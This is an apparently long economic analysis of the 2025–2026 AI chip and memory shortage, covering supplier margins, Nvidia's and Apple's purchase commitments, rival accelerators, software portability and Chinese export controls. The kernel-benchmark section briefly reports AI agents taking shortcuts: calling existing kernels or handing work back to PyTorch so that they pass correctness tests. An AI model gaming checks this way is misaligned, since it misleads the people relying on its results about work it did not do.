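The accounts for the end of 2025 show how the main suppliers were doing before most of the 2026 rise in memory prices.

| Company | Position in its market | Quarterly revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | About 70% of foundry revenue | $33.7 billion | 54% |
| SK Hynix | About 60% of HBM | 32.8 trillion won (about $23 billion) | 58% |
| Samsung, chip division | Memory, and a smaller foundry | 44 trillion won (about $30 billion) | 37% |
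| Micron | About 20% of HBM | $13.6 billion | 45% |
| ASML | The only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | €9.7 billion | About 35% |

Micron's quarter ended in November 2025 and the others' in December. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, research and overheads. Memory became much more expensive during 2026, so the memory makers' margins have probably risen since.

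All of these markets are highly concentrated. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix shipped 62 percent of HBM in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 percent and Samsung 17 percent. Those shares give a concentration index of about 4,600. TSMC's share alone adds 4,900 to the index for foundries, and the index for extreme-ultraviolet machines is 10,000, the maximum.

The slowest and most concentrated layer doesn't always earn the highest margin. ASML is in that position and has the lowest margin in the table. Electricity is an even clearer exception. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses about $700 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Nvidia expects to sell about $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Utilities in many places charge regulated rates, so they can't freely raise prices when power runs short. Much of the benefit of a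 shortage goes to companies that already own a site with a grid connection.

Nvidia also benefits, because a customer with a fixed supply of power wants as many tokens as possible from each watt and will pay more for the chip that provides them. Nvidia's expected sales per gigawatt were about $18 billion for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell, and the same amount of power now brings it more than twice as much revenue as it did two generations ago.

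### Why TSMC has not charged more

TSMC could almost certainly have raised its prices further. Suppose it charges $20,000 for a wafer, the disc of silicon on which it prints the chips, and a wafer yields 40 working processors. Nvidia then pays TSMC $1,000 for the processors in an accelerator that contains two. Doubling the wafer price would add another $1,000, or about 3 percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Nvidia would surely pay that rather than go without the processors.

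TSMC's managers call their pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and they have good commercial reasons for restraint. A customer designs a chip for one foundry's process years before the chip goes on sale, and moving the design to another foundry means redoing much of the work. Customers who expected TSMC to exploit this would hesitate to depend on it, and some might pay Intel or Samsung to become serious alternatives. Leaving customers some of the profit gives them less reason to finance a rival and keeps the orders that fill TSMC's factories in bad years.

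TSMC may be showing less restraint on prices. Its gross margin rose from 54 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in the last quarter of 2025, although fuller factories and better yields account for part of the increase.

Memory makers have much less reason to hold back on price. Their products are largely interchangeable, and they renegotiate many prices every few months. When memory was plentiful in 2023, buyers paid less than it cost to make, so the makers charge what they can when it is scarce.

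### Nvidia as a buyer of memory

Nvidia sells a scarce product, but it also has to buy scarce memory. In August 2026 it reported "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, then settle at 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028). Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the expected margin decline the only blemish in the results and also attributed it to memory prices.

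Nvidia could earn the same profit on each system even at a lower margin. At a margin of 75 percent, it has $25 of direct costs for every $100 of sales. If memory raises those costs to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5 percent, the middle of the forecast for January. If Nvidia then raises its price by $3.50, it earns $75 again, but on sales of $103.50. The margin is then 72.5 percent, the middle of the forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia has said that price increases will take effect at the start of that year.

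The forecasts are therefore consistent with Nvidia expecting to pass on its extra costs dollar for dollar, though it might do better. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have received notice of AI server price increases above 15 percent. If Nvidia raised its own prices by 15 percent and had a margin of 72.5 percent, it would earn about $83 on a product that used to sell for $100 and earn it $75. But server prices also include other companies' parts, and not every customer faces so large an increase.

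In the example, a designer could raise its price only if demand had grown or it had been charging less than buyers would pay. Both are probably true of Nvidia. It said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in fiscal 2028, but that it would have enough supply to grow only about 70 percent. By those figures, about 15 percent of demand would go unmet. The true gap is probably smaller, because buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent, partly because it had secured more supply.

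Eastmoney reports that Nvidia also charges customers uniform prices instead of selling its scarce systems to the highest bidder, and first supplies those with a finished site and the money to pay. If the designer in the example charged 50 instead of 60, buyers would want 50 accelerators, 10 more than were available, and those who received one would keep some of the gain from the shortage.

Cloud companies seem to be in that position. According to the same account, some multi-year rental contracts for Hopper GPUs, which are now two generations old, were renewed at up to twice the original price, and the rental price of Blackwell's B300 GPU had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. The Hopper figure is a maximum, and Nvidia has an interest in publicising it. Still, old computers normally get cheaper to rent. A general shortage of computing power would explain why an old model became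 more valuable, while a newer model's software or speed would not.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's main defence against shortages is to order early. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, "primarily related to the procurement of memory". These commitments are promises to buy, and Nvidia may not have paid any of the money yet.

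Several outlets reported in November that the figure had reached $390 billion. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, and Eastmoney describe this as supply or purchase commitments. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, refers only to "commitments", and gives $540 billion as the total promised to suppliers and customers. The wording matters because Nvidia's July total was already $366 billion once it added cloud contracts, leases, investments and equipment. If the $390 billion is that wider total, the increase was $24 billion, not $111 billion. Nvidia's formal quarterly report would show which total the figure represents, but Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, notes that the company said it would file the report some weeks after the results instead of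 on the same day.

The July figures are detailed enough to show how far ahead Nvidia had bought.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on three quarters of results and its forecast for the fourth. If revenue then grew 75 percent, it would reach about $740 billion in fiscal 2028, and at a margin of 72.5 percent the direct costs would be about $204 billion. The $87 billion in purchase commitments covers less than half of that. Nvidia had also promised to buy about $26 billion more in the second half of fiscal 2027 than it needed for that period's sales, and it can presumably use the surplus the following year. Even with that surplus included, its commitments covered only a little over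 half of its likely costs for fiscal 2028.

Kerravala reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia's supply agreements last until the end of the decade. But as of July, only 4 percent of the promised spending was due after January 2029.

These orders protected Nvidia from a memory shortage better than from high prices. If Nvidia had fixed a low price for most of its memory before the surge, as the designer that prepaid at 15 did, its margin should have held steady. Instead, its margin forecast fell in the quarter when the commitments more than doubled. Either the contracts guarantee a quantity without fixing the price, or Nvidia signed many of them after prices had risen.

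### Apple as a buyer of memory

Apple buys ordinary memory, not HBM, but the same companies make both in many of the same factories. Apple's reported gross margin for the September quarter was higher than a year earlier, but it included tariff refunds that had nothing to do with its products. Without the refunds, the margin fell, based on figures in *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026).

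| Quarter | Reported gross margin | Without tariff refunds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | About 48% |
| September 2026 | 47.9% | About 47% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 45–46% | 45–46% |

Six Colors attributes the expected fall in Apple's margin in December entirely to memory. Memory is probably the main cause, but Siri AI's cloud costs and the revenue Apple now defers for it will also affect the margin. John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in September, called the price increases "unprecedented", according to coverage collected in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). He expects memory to become even more expensive in 2027.

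Apple has raised its prices while also accepting a lower margin. As with Nvidia, the margin can fall while profit stays steady. Suppose a $1,000 phone costs Apple $520 and contains 12 gigabytes of memory. If memory goes up by $5 a gigabyte, Apple's cost rises to $580. If Apple then raises the price to $1,060, it still earns $480, but its margin falls from 48 to about 45 percent. The main risk for Apple is that some people will not pay the extra $60, or will keep their old phone for another year.

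The same increase hurts other phone makers more. A company that sells a $200 phone with 8 gigabytes of memory might earn $30 on it. The increase costs that company $40, more than its whole profit, but costs Apple an eighth of its profit on an iPhone. Apple can outbid such companies for scarce memory, so a shortage that hurts its margin may still help it win customers from them. There is some evidence of this in computers, where Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any earlier year, while Nvidia reported in August that high memory prices were slowing consumer PC sales.

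Apple also ordered ahead. Its purchase obligations for manufacturing rose by $33 billion in the September quarter, more than half the direct cost of its products and services that quarter. Much of the increase came from memory prices, but Apple had also just launched new products and was heading into its busiest season. Nvidia's obligations rose by $160 billion between April and July, more than six times its direct costs for that quarter, so it has bet far more heavily on continued growth.

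Apple's supply of processors has begun to improve. TSMC now makes the chips for the latest iPhones and Macs on its newest manufacturing process, which relieves pressure on its older processes. But the bottleneck is shifting to memory, and Apple expected this to leave it short of Macs and iPads through the holiday season.

### How memory profits have vanished before

Profits from a shortage can disappear very quickly. SK Hynix's annual results show how quickly.

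| Year | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 52% |
| 2019 | 27.0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 2023 | 32.8 | −7.7 | −24% |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 47.2 | 49% |

In 2018 cloud companies were buying all the memory they could get. By the following year they had stockpiled too much, and SK Hynix's operating profit fell 87 percent, although it was still one of only three large producers and its technology was as good as ever. The next collapse came after people bought computers and phones early, during the pandemic. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won, and Micron had a negative gross margin for its fiscal year, meaning it sold chips for less than they cost to make. All three companies cut production or investment, which left them with less capacity when demand for AI took off.

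Concentration didn't prevent either collapse. Three companies that together held more than 90 percent of the market still cut prices to fill their factories, because an idle memory factory costs almost as much as a busy one.

Makers sell HBM under contracts agreed well in advance, which some people cite as a reason to expect this boom to last longer. Micron said in December 2025 that it had already settled the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. Such contracts delay a fall in prices, but they expire. If customers cancel or reduce too many HBM orders, a maker could also use the silicon for ordinary memory and push that price down too. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until January 2028. Factories started in 2026 would reach full production at about that time or soon after, and a slowdown in AI spending could then bring prices down sharply.

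Nvidia would gain from cheaper memory only on orders it had not yet placed. Suppose the designer in the example agreed to pay 30 for memory at the height of the shortage, and the price of an accelerator then falls to 30. With 10 of other costs, it loses 10 on every one it sells. Nvidia took a smaller loss of this kind in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, a $4.5 billion charge mostly for stock and orders of the H20, a chip for China whose export the US government had restricted. If Nvidia had to write off a tenth of its $279 billion in commitments, it would lose $28 billion, more than a third of its operating income in the October quarter.

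### Whether early orders keep rivals short

The shortage might last longer for Nvidia's rivals than for Nvidia. A designer with an excellent accelerator earns nothing from it without memory, packaging and a data center with the power to run it. Micron sold all its HBM for 2026 in advance, so a company that finished a new accelerator in the middle of that year could get Micron's memory only if another buyer gave some up. Nvidia's size makes it easier to sign enormous orders, which secure the parts it needs to increase its sales.

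The title of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is the most alarming version of this argument. The $530 billion matches the sum of everything Nvidia had promised by August, including leases, investments and support for customers, but only $279 billion of it was for supplies. Those supply orders covered little more than half of Nvidia's likely costs for the following year, so they look more like an attempt to meet demand than an attempt to buy up parts it doesn't need.

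Hoarding would not be profitable in the example either. If one designer already owned all 40 units of memory and left 5 unused, its income after paying for other inputs would fall from 2,000 to 1,925. The risk to competition develops more slowly, because a rival that cannot deliver for two years loses the customers and income it needs to improve its next chip. Carlton and Waldman described this kind of lasting harm.

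Early orders can also increase the total supply. After the 2023 slump, memory makers are more willing to build a factory if a customer has promised to buy the output, and some of the new capacity may later serve other chip designers. Other companies besides Nvidia can make such promises. In October 2025 OpenAI, which has since announced its own accelerator, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month. The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy, but they show that memory makers will negotiate with a large customer that wants to depend less on Nvidia.

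Nvidia's promises exclude rivals most directly in electric power. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio, where SB Energy, a company backed by Japan's SoftBank, is to provide about 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI. That is more than half the capacity Nvidia expected all its neocloud partners to have at the end of 2026. Under Nvidia's terms, the campus will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, for leases of 20 years. A memory maker can sell its next batch to AMD or Google, but rivals cannot install accelerators at this site until the lease ends or an exception applies. However, lenders might not have financed so large a campus without Nvidia's guarantee.

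## The case that rival chips will wear down Nvidia's lead

Several of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own accelerators, which gives Nvidia good reason to reserve a site for 20 years. People who expect these chips to wear down Nvidia's lead argue that customers can save enough by avoiding its high margin to cover the cost of developing them. At a gross margin of 75 percent, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs Nvidia $7,500 to supply. A company that buys 500,000 of them pays about $11 billion more than Nvidia's cost, and it could design a chip and rewrite its software for a fraction of that.

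The few companies that buy on that scale make up most of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers too.

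### When designing a chip pays

A company that designs its own accelerator has a large fixed cost for engineers, design tools, test chips and new kernels. It then saves something on every Nvidia chip it no longer has to buy. If F is the fixed cost of one generation and s is the saving per Nvidia chip replaced, the design pays for itself after

N = F / s

replacements.

Suppose Nvidia's chip costs $30,000 and its networking, building and electricity add $20,000. The company's own chip costs $12,000 to have made and needs the same $20,000 of everything else. If it does a fraction r of the work of Nvidia's chip, the company needs 1/r of them for each one it replaces, so

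s = 50,000 − 32,000/r

With a fixed cost of $1 billion, the break-even depends heavily on how good the chip is.

| Output relative to Nvidia's chip | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Nvidia chips it must replace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18,000 | about 56,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 70% | about $4,300 | about 233,000 |
| 64% or less | none | no number is enough |

The company's chip costs 40 percent as much as Nvidia's but has to do more than 64 percent as much work, because a weak chip uses as much space and power as a strong one. A company that needs 20,000 chips in total could not recover the $1 billion even if its chip were as good as Nvidia's. Volume is much less of an obstacle for the largest buyers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, counting all makes. At that pace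 it installs 100,000 in just over two weeks.

Nvidia could respond by cutting its price. At $24,000, a rival chip with 80 percent of the output would save only $4,000, and the break-even would rise to 250,000 chips. But a customer that still bought 500,000 Nvidia chips would save $3 billion from the cut, three times what it had spent on its own design. A hyperscaler can therefore profit from designing a chip it hardly uses, as long as Nvidia believes the hyperscaler would use it. Nvidia reportedly charges its customers uniform prices, so it would have to extend a large buyer's discount to everyone, which makes a price cut less likely.

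### The chips that compete with Nvidia's

Most of these companies have outside help with their chips. Google designs the logic of its TPUs, and Broadcom turns the design into a physical layout, adds the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and manages production at TSMC. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, works with design firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

| Chip | Designer | Known users | Scale |
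|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom | Google, Anthropic, Apple, Meta | About 3 million chips in 2026 |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nearly 500,000 in one group of sites by late 2025 |
| Maia | Microsoft | Microsoft, for its own services and OpenAI's models | Not disclosed |
| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | Meta | Hundreds of thousands |
| Instinct | AMD | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | 6 gigawatts promised to OpenAI and 6 to Meta |
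| Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | OpenAI | First use planned for late 2026 |

Google's programme is the largest. By Epoch AI's count, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, about four-fifths of it in TPUs. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, while Anthropic trains and serves Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Two of the leading families of models therefore don't depend on Nvidia alone, which rules out the claim that such models can run only on CUDA. An ordinary company might not manage the same, since Google and Anthropic employ some of the best engineers in the field.

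Google now also sells TPUs for use in other companies' data centres, and recorded its first revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026. By October they were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of its cloud business, whose revenue had risen 103 percent to $30.7 billion (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Google's parent company says demand comes from nearly 100 customers (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace*, 2026). Meta runs TPUs in its own buildings (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*), and Oracle has added them to its cloud (Deutscher, *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, 2026). OpenAI also intends to buy some, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI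 Build-Out* (2026), but the terms are not known.

Anthropic has made the biggest commitment. Its filing to go public lists about $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and GPUs, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the part tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and at that rate it would take 45 years to spend $800 billion. Anthropic has chosen the chips it wants if it keeps growing very fast, but if it doesn't, Google and other suppliers may never receive much of the money.

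Morgan Stanley expects direct sales of Google's TPUs to reach $84 billion in 2027, according to a Korean report, *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). That would be about 11 percent of the revenue implied by Nvidia's own growth forecast for roughly the same period, making Google a serious but far smaller competitor.

TPU buyers also have to buy from a competitor. 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) reports that Google allocates TPUs first to its own frontier AI research, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have reason to worry about coming last. Nvidia publishes models too, but it doesn't run a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

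Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026) reports that annualised revenue from Amazon's custom chips passed $25 billion in mid-2026. That total includes general-purpose processors and networking chips, so revenue from its Trainium AI chips is smaller. In December Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a version for inference. Trainium4 should arrive in the second half of 2027 with up to ten times the computing power of Trainium3, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). Amazon plans to sell Trainium to other companies' data centres from late 2027. SemiAnalysis, whose writers once called Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", now credits Amazon with "impressive momentum" in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

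Microsoft and Meta mostly keep their chips for their own use. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it would serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among other models. Meta first built chips for the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements, which change less from year to year than language models do. It has since planned MTIA chips for generating text and images.

Unlike the hyperscalers, AMD designs accelerators mainly to sell. Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's early Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft. To win larger orders, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as deliveries proceed and AMD's share price rises. It later offered Meta similar terms. AMD is in effect paying customers to switch, so some of its sales growth will cost shareholders more than its gross margin suggests.

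Broadcom's accounts are the best public measure of how fast custom chips are growing. Its revenue from AI chips rose 221 percent to $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, up 236 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). The forecast equals about 20 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, up from about 13 percent a year earlier. The ratio overstates the scale of custom accelerators because Broadcom also sells networking chips, but understates it because buyers pay less for a custom chip than for a comparable one from Nvidia. Hyperscalers that leave Nvidia for Broadcom's chips still have to pay Broadcom, so they don't keep Nvidia's whole margin.

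Google is competing with Nvidia by selling an integrated system. Thomas Kurian, who runs its cloud business, told investors that it sells hardware, compilers and system software together, "much more than just a chip". If he is right about what customers want, Nvidia could lose sales even if integration remains just as valuable.

### Moving software to another chip

A compiler can automate much of the work of moving a model to another chip. When a developer turns on PyTorch's compiler, it records the model's operations, merges those it can and generates kernels for the merged steps. Suppose a model multiplies every number in a table by two, adds one and replaces negative results with zero. Three separate kernels would each read the table from HBM and write it back. A merged kernel reads and writes it only once, cutting memory traffic by two-thirds.

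On GPUs, PyTorch's compiler writes most of its kernels in Triton, a portable language developed at OpenAI. A Triton programmer specifies the operations on a tile of data, and Triton's compiler divides the work among the chip's arithmetic units. A chip designer that supports Triton well therefore gets usable versions of thousands of kernels it did not write.

Google's alternative is JAX, a framework that passes a model to a compiler called XLA. The developer marks how to divide the model's tables among the chips, and XLA works out what each chip should calculate and what data they must exchange. XLA can produce code for TPUs, GPUs and several other accelerators. JAX's main weakness is that fewer people use it. Jassy recalls in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) that people once expected Google's earlier framework, TensorFlow, to dominate, but PyTorch is now much bigger. PyTorch's success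 left TPUs best supported in frameworks that most outside developers did not use, and Google has since had to improve its support for PyTorch.

AMD's software, ROCm, is closer to a copy of CUDA. It includes a language so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert most source code automatically. The converted code usually runs correctly, but it may be slow. For example, Nvidia's GPUs apply each instruction to 32 numbers at a time and AMD's Instinct chips to 64, so a kernel that divides its work into groups of 32 can leave half of an AMD chip's arithmetic units idle.

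### AI that writes kernels

AI agents can now do some of the tuning that a compiler leaves undone. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by giving them the same 110 PyTorch operations on six kinds of accelerator: Nvidia's A100, three Chinese makes (Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar) and two unnamed ones. The agents wrote in Triton, could run their code and read the errors, and had 30 minutes for each operation.

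A kernel had to give the right answer for many combinations of table size, number format and memory layout. To catch cheating, the researchers scanned the code for calls to existing kernels and ran each program again with the new kernel disabled. If the output stayed the same, the new kernel had not done the work. On Nvidia's chip, they also used the hardware's records to confirm that a Triton kernel had run. In the simpler tests, where a model wrote code without running it, the checks caught 43 shortcuts.

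| Accelerator | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AKO4all: correct | AKO4all: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 88% | 1.09 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 88% | 1.08 |
| Iluvatar | 83% | 0.83 | 80% | 1.07 |
| Unnamed platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 84% | 0.30 |
| Unnamed platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 86% | 1.12 |

Both agents used the model Claude Opus 4.6, and AKO4all adds a procedure for optimising kernels. Speed is relative to the existing kernel on the same accelerator, averaged over the operations that the agent got right. AKO4all slightly beat the existing kernels on four of the five rival platforms and only matched them on Nvidia's. But another agent, AutoKernel, which used the weaker GLM-5.0 model, fell from 87 percent correct on Nvidia to 25 percent on Iluvatar, where the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. When the task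 was to replace routines from Nvidia's own cuBLAS library, Claude Code got 94 percent right, but its versions ran at about half the speed of the originals.

Claude Code used up to twice as many tokens when working on a rival platform as on Nvidia's, a difference Zang and colleagues call a "portability tax". The whole study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that average price, the extra tokens on the most expensive platform cost around $120. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be much less than an engineer's monthly salary.

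Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, using 30 operations from real services, drawn from the records of more than 10,000 accelerators at the Chinese company Alibaba. They weighted each operation by its share of serving time and calculated the fastest speed the hardware would allow. They then asked six agents to write kernels in a programming language that the models had hardly seen in training. The best agent scored 10.7 percent of the hardware limit, and none outperformed the kernels Alibaba already used. Some agents passed by handing the work back to PyTorch. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct answers 85 percent of the time, but the chip spent only 44 percent of its time in kernels written in the new language.

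The researchers then built a specialised agent with access to measurements from the chip and a library of reference kernels. Its kernels outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned versions on both attention operations they tested. One kind of attention took up 36 percent of the serving time they recorded, and the top five operations took up about 64 percent, so a rival chip needs a few excellent kernels much more urgently than thousands of adequate ones.

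AI agents may help most on the chips with the least software. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports that agents learned to program a sparsely documented chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI. In 12 days they produced three kernels that ran on average 9.3 times as fast as the official ones. In *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026), agents made kernels 5.1 times as fast as PyTorch's on an Intel GPU but raised the throughput of a whole model on Nvidia's B200 by only 2 percent. Those two results exaggerate the difference, because the Nvidia test measured a complete system against Nvidia's best serving software. Nvidia benefits from agents too, since *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports fast kernels for Blackwell that no person wrote or tuned. But *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) found that a model wrote correct kernels more often in Triton, which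 is portable, than in CUDA, so agents may also lead to more new code being written in Triton.

Cheaper porting would affect small buyers most. If agents cut porting costs by 90%, the buyer of 1,000 chips in the earlier example would pay a premium of $500 a chip to stay with Nvidia, down from $5,000. The largest buyers' premium would fall from $400 to $40, a small change relative to a $30,000 price. Even the small buyer would still have to test its model and learn to keep a new kind of cluster running, and faster kernels help little with either task.

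### China's forced experiment

Chinese companies have had to move away from Nvidia whether or not switching made financial sense. In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the United States restricted those too. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, an older Hopper chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue, but the Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

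Many Chinese developers used Nvidia's chips anyway by renting them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is strong evidence that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute, since Moonshot could presumably have switched to them already if they were.

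The main substitute is Ascend, made by the telecoms company Huawei. Its counterpart to CUDA is CANN, a set of compilers, libraries and drivers that Huawei has been making open source, and a plug-in lets PyTorch use it. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack and used about four times the electricity. That works out to a little under a third of a Blackwell GPU's computing power per Ascend chip, and more than twice the energy per calculation. The system is more attractive in China than it would be elsewhere, because buyers there may be unable to get any other.

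Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on about 8,000 of its Ascend chips, and the Chinese developer Zhipu trained an image model on Ascend chips too. Inference has been easier to move off Nvidia chips than training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers at its offices, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. This fits the earlier argument that faults and communication tie customers to Nvidia most strongly when thousands of chips have to work together.

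China is a poor test of how much CUDA alone matters, because Huawei's chips and software are both worse than Nvidia's. Huawei can't use TSMC's best processes, and its Chinese foundry has no extreme-ultraviolet machines. If a model trains slowly on Huawei's Ascend chips, the cause may be its CANN software, the processor, the memory or the connections. China's experience does show that a large group of skilled developers can build a working alternative within a few years if they have no choice, and that many still prefer Nvidia when they can choose.

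The controls could also weaken Nvidia outside China. Chinese chip makers have to support PyTorch and Triton to win customers, which gives them a reason to improve tools that Nvidia's other rivals also use. *KernelGenBench* came partly from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has an interest in software that works across several Chinese chips. Huawei could also export its systems, but it will have few to spare as long as its factories can't satisfy Chinese demand.

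### Why Nvidia's lead may last

Nvidia now introduces a new generation nearly every year, while a custom chip can take two or three years to design. Suppose a hyperscaler designs a chip to match Nvidia's current one, but by the time it arrives, Nvidia has released a chip that does 1.5 times the work. If Nvidia still charges $30,000, the hyperscaler's saving per Nvidia chip replaced falls from $18,000 to $2,000, and it must replace 500,000 Nvidia chips to break even instead of 56,000. If Nvidia charges $40,000 for the new chip, the saving is $12,000 and the break-even is only about 83,000 chips. Yearly releases protect Nvidia mainly when it passes much of the improvement on to its customers.

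Nvidia's rivals are also speeding up. Google used to introduce a TPU every two years and has now produced two in one year, according to *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026). So it has to pay the fixed cost of a new chip more often, which is easier for Google than for a company with a tenth of its volume.

GPUs are also more flexible than most custom chips. A chip designer has to guess years ahead what models will need, and a change in how models handle attention or divide work among experts can make a specialised circuit much less useful. In the example, if a custom chip's output falls to half that of Nvidia's, it costs $14,000 more per Nvidia chip replaced instead of saving $18,000. A large company can limit this risk by using its own chips for stable work and buying Nvidia's for research. Meta's early use of MTIA for ranking posts fits that pattern, which leaves Nvidia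 with the customers who will pay most for flexibility.

An Nvidia chip is easier to resell or rent out because many companies can use it. If it were worth $7,000 at the end of its working life and a custom chip with 80 percent of its output were worth nothing, the saving on the custom chip would shrink from $10,000 to $3,000. The break-even would more than triple, to about 333,000 chips. A GPU that any cloud company can use is also better security for a loan. But Google's TPU sales to other companies may slowly remove this advantage, because each new customer makes a used TPU easier to resell or rent out.

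Rivals also need the same foundry and memory as Nvidia. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that analysts cut their estimate of Google's TPU production in 2026 from about 4 million to about 3 million because TSMC could not package enough of them, and that they expect 5 to 6 million in 2027. Amazon faces the same limit, and *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links its decision to sell chips outside its own cloud to TSMC's capacity. During a shortage, a TPU that uses packaging Nvidia would otherwise have bought takes the place of an Nvidia chip and adds little to the total supply. Google's and Amazon's chips could therefore keep gaining customers for some time before they force Nvidia to lower its prices.

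## How AI spending is divided, and the case for clouds, AI developers and users

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was more than six times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. Some investors and economists think such figures are typical of an early building phase, when companies buy equipment for services they hope to sell later. They expect supply to catch up with demand, equipment sales to slow, and much of Nvidia's profit to pass to cloud companies, AI developers, application makers or users.

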